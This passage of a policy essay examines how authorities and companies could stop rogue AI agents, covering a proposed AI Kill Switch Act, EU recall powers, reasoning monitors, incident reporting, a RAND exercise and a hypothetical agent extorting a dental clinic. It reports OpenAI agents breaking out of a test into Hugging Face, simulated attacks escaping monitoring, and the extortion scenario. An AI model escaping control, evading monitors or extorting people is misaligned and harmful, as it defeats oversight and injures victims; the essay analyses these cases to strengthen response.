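U.S. legislators have also proposed letting the government order the shutdown of an AI system. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would require certain companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from running, suspend individual accounts and shut the whole system down. It would also require them to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days.

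After an incident, the department could order a company to take any of these steps. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime, and disobeying could cost it up to $20 million a day. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, which would help investigators.

The bill covers a company only if it offers the system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Someone running an agent at home would meet neither condition. The computing used to develop the system must also have cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. A 27-billion-parameter model falls far below that. If H100s run at 40% of their full speed and rent for $3 an hour, the roughly 5 × 10²⁴ operations needed to train one cost:

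5 × 10²⁴ ÷ (990 trillion per second × 0.4) ≈ 12.6 billion seconds, or 3.5 million GPU-hours

3.5 million × $3 ≈ $10.5 million

A much larger open model might meet the cost test. The bill could then apply to an inference company that earned enough from serving that model, but only for agents using that company's service.

Rep. Ted Lieu said in August that the bill as written wouldn't affect open-weight models, because people can change them however they like after release (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). He didn't rule out including them in an alert system later. The bill would also have the department revise its definitions every year and consider how developers make weights available. But even if the definitions covered open-weight models, no one would be able to carry out an order, because the developer can't stop a downloaded copy and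 the department can't serve an order on an operator it hasn't found.

The bill might not have covered the break-in that prompted it. It excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company doesn't offer to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). OpenAI's agents got out during a test, and the model was unreleased. In late November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted it passed before the new Congress begins in January, when Democrats will control both chambers. Giella's *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (2026) reports that President Trump had threatened to become "Mr. Veto" if that happened, though AI is one of the few subjects with support in both parties.

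The European Commission already has a similar power. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model from the EU market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). The public doesn't know whether the Commission has used this power, because the EU's AI Office publishes nothing about it. Even a recall wouldn't remove a private copy if its holder ignored the order.

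OpenAI is building its own shutdown system. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes monitors that read its models' written reasoning and alert staff to dangerous behaviour. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI eventually aims to shut down severe cases without waiting for a person. It found that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

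On 2 September, OpenAI told Representatives Greg Casar and Doris Matsui that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). OpenAI did not provide the logs of the July break-in, which Casar called deeply concerning. The system could stop agents running on OpenAI's servers within minutes, but it could not stop a self-hosted agent, even one using an open-weight model OpenAI had published, because OpenAI can't see that agent's reasoning or pause its machine.

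Other companies' plans have the same limit. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a Salesforce product that lets a business halt one of its agents by blocking the agent's credentials. The business has to install the product first, which a malicious operator has no reason to do. Monitoring can also fail on a company's own systems. Axios reports that 20 of 40 simulated attacks escaped Anthropic's monitoring in all ten trials.

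### Who would coordinate a response?

Chan and colleagues propose a reporting system for agents. It would have tools for people and other agents to file reports, filters to remove worthless ones, and a way to analyse and answer large numbers of them. They see it as a partial substitute for monitoring when agents run locally. No intermediary can watch such an agent, but its victims and any honest agents it deals with can still report what it did to them.

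This works only if the reports contain useful information. Chan and colleagues warn that a person who has dealt with an anonymous agent may know nothing that helps an investigation, and that attackers could flood the system with false reports to distract the authorities. Requiring proof that a real person stands behind each report could reduce the flood but would also deter some victims from reporting. Chan and colleagues leave open which organisation should respond when the agent runs on somebody's own computer, and until one has that job, better reports may only improve the record of the harm.

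Mittelsteadt and colleagues divide the response to autonomous hacking agents into four layers: delaying the spread of dangerous abilities (for example, by filtering hacking material out of training data), defending likely targets, detecting attacks, and disrupting them (for example, by suspending a rented machine). They want governments to prioritize detection, because responders can't disrupt an attack they haven't noticed.

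They also propose an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, through which model companies, cloud hosts and other providers would share warning signs and coordinate action. A common alert format would let one company act on another's report without having to interpret it first. The exchange could help when an agent uses several companies' services. It would help less with the case that worries Mittelsteadt and colleagues even more, an agent running an open model on private infrastructure that no model company or host can reach. The exchange might still receive reports from that agent's victims, but no member could shut the agent down.

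Pooling reports could also show that many agents share one operator. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes Moltbook, a social network for agents where about 17,000 people ran 1.5 million agent accounts. Police who treated every account as a separate suspect would waste most of their time. Csernatoni and Pawlak argue that the EU's rules suit human operators and unchanging software, but fit badly with autonomous agents that act at machine speed.

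RAND tested how senior officials might handle a much larger crisis. It ran a two-hour exercise four times in 2025, in which a total of 50 participants, including current and former officials, played the US president's top national security advisers (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide.

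The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, for example around Taiwan. If an AI agent had acted alone, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They thought the United States could hardly deter China and seek its help at the same time. Some measures made sense in either case, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have taken over.

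The players also found that they had no good way to shut down selected systems. They didn't know which ones were most at risk, or how to coordinate a shutdown with the companies that owned them. Smith and colleagues designed the exercise to expose such gaps, so it can't show how likely the crisis is or whether a particular plan would work. The distinction the players drew is also useful in smaller cases, because a host, unlike a prosecutor, can act without knowing who is responsible.

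### An extortion agent in three places

Suppose an agent breaks into a dental clinic's server and copies its patient records. It then emails the clinic, threatening to publish the records unless it receives $20,000 in USDT within 72 hours. The agent runs on a 27-billion-parameter open-weight model, and its operator is anonymous. The clinic's log shows the IP address the attack came from.

The clinic should first disconnect the server and save the log and the complete email. It should then send these reports without telling the agent:

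1. To the company that owns the address in the log, with the log extract and exact times.
2. To the mail provider, with the complete email, asking it to close the account and keep its records.
3. To the police, with the same evidence and the wallet address, so that they can ask Tether to freeze it.
4. To the main companies that serve open models, with the email's exact wording, so that they can search their outputs for it.
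5. To the national computer emergency team, with the log, so that it can warn other clinics.

The clinic can report to an AI incident database later, but it should send all five reports on the first day, because waiting for a reply to one before sending the next could use up the 72 hours.

Nobody has measured most of the delays that follow, so the times below are mainly assumptions.

| Step | Time | Basis |
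|---|---|---|
| A company reads and checks the complaint | 1 day | Assumed |
| An inference company finds the email's wording and closes the account | 1 day | Assumed |
| A cloud host waits for its customer to answer | 1 day | Amazon's published deadline |
| Police obtain login records from the mail provider | 14 days | Assumed |
| Police obtain the customer's name and address from the internet provider | 14 days | Assumed |
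| Police obtain and carry out a search warrant | 7 days | Assumed |
| A foreign government answers a request for evidence | About 10 months | Average for requests to the US, estimated in 2013 |
| A lawsuit against unknown defendants produces names | About 2 months | Measured in the Microsoft case, from filing |

In all three arrangements, the mail provider probably acts first, after about a day. This closes one mailbox, but the agent keeps running and can write again from another account. The next table shows who can stop the agent itself, assuming that it doesn't hide behind a relay and that the police take the case immediately.

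| Where the model runs | First to stop the agent | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted inference, with the harness at home | The inference company | 1 + 1 = 2 days |
| Rented machine, which also runs the harness | The cloud host | 1 + 1 = 2 days |
| Operator's own computer | The police | 14 + 14 + 7 = 35 days |

With hosted inference or a rented machine, the agent stops a day before the deadline if somebody reads the complaint within a day. If that takes three days, the agent stops on the fourth day, which is too late. One day may be optimistic, given how slowly most of the hacked websites in Vasek and Moore's experiment were cleaned up. Stopping the agent in time also depends on the inference company having kept its outputs and the clinic having written to the right company. A host that suspended the machine without waiting for its customer's answer would stop the agent a day sooner.

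Stopping the agent doesn't recover the records. A malicious operator who has a copy can publish them by hand, or restart the agent with another provider within hours. Freezing the wallet may make the extortion pointless, but it doesn't prevent publication. If the operator has lost interest and the only copy is on the rented machine, a suspension may well end the threat.

If the agent runs on the operator's own computer, the police arrive 32 days after the deadline, even on these favourable assumptions. If the operator is abroad, they may arrive a year after it. So the clinic can't count on anyone stopping the agent in time. It should use the 72 hours to warn its patients, fix the vulnerability the agent used to get in, and prepare to ask websites to remove the records if they appear.
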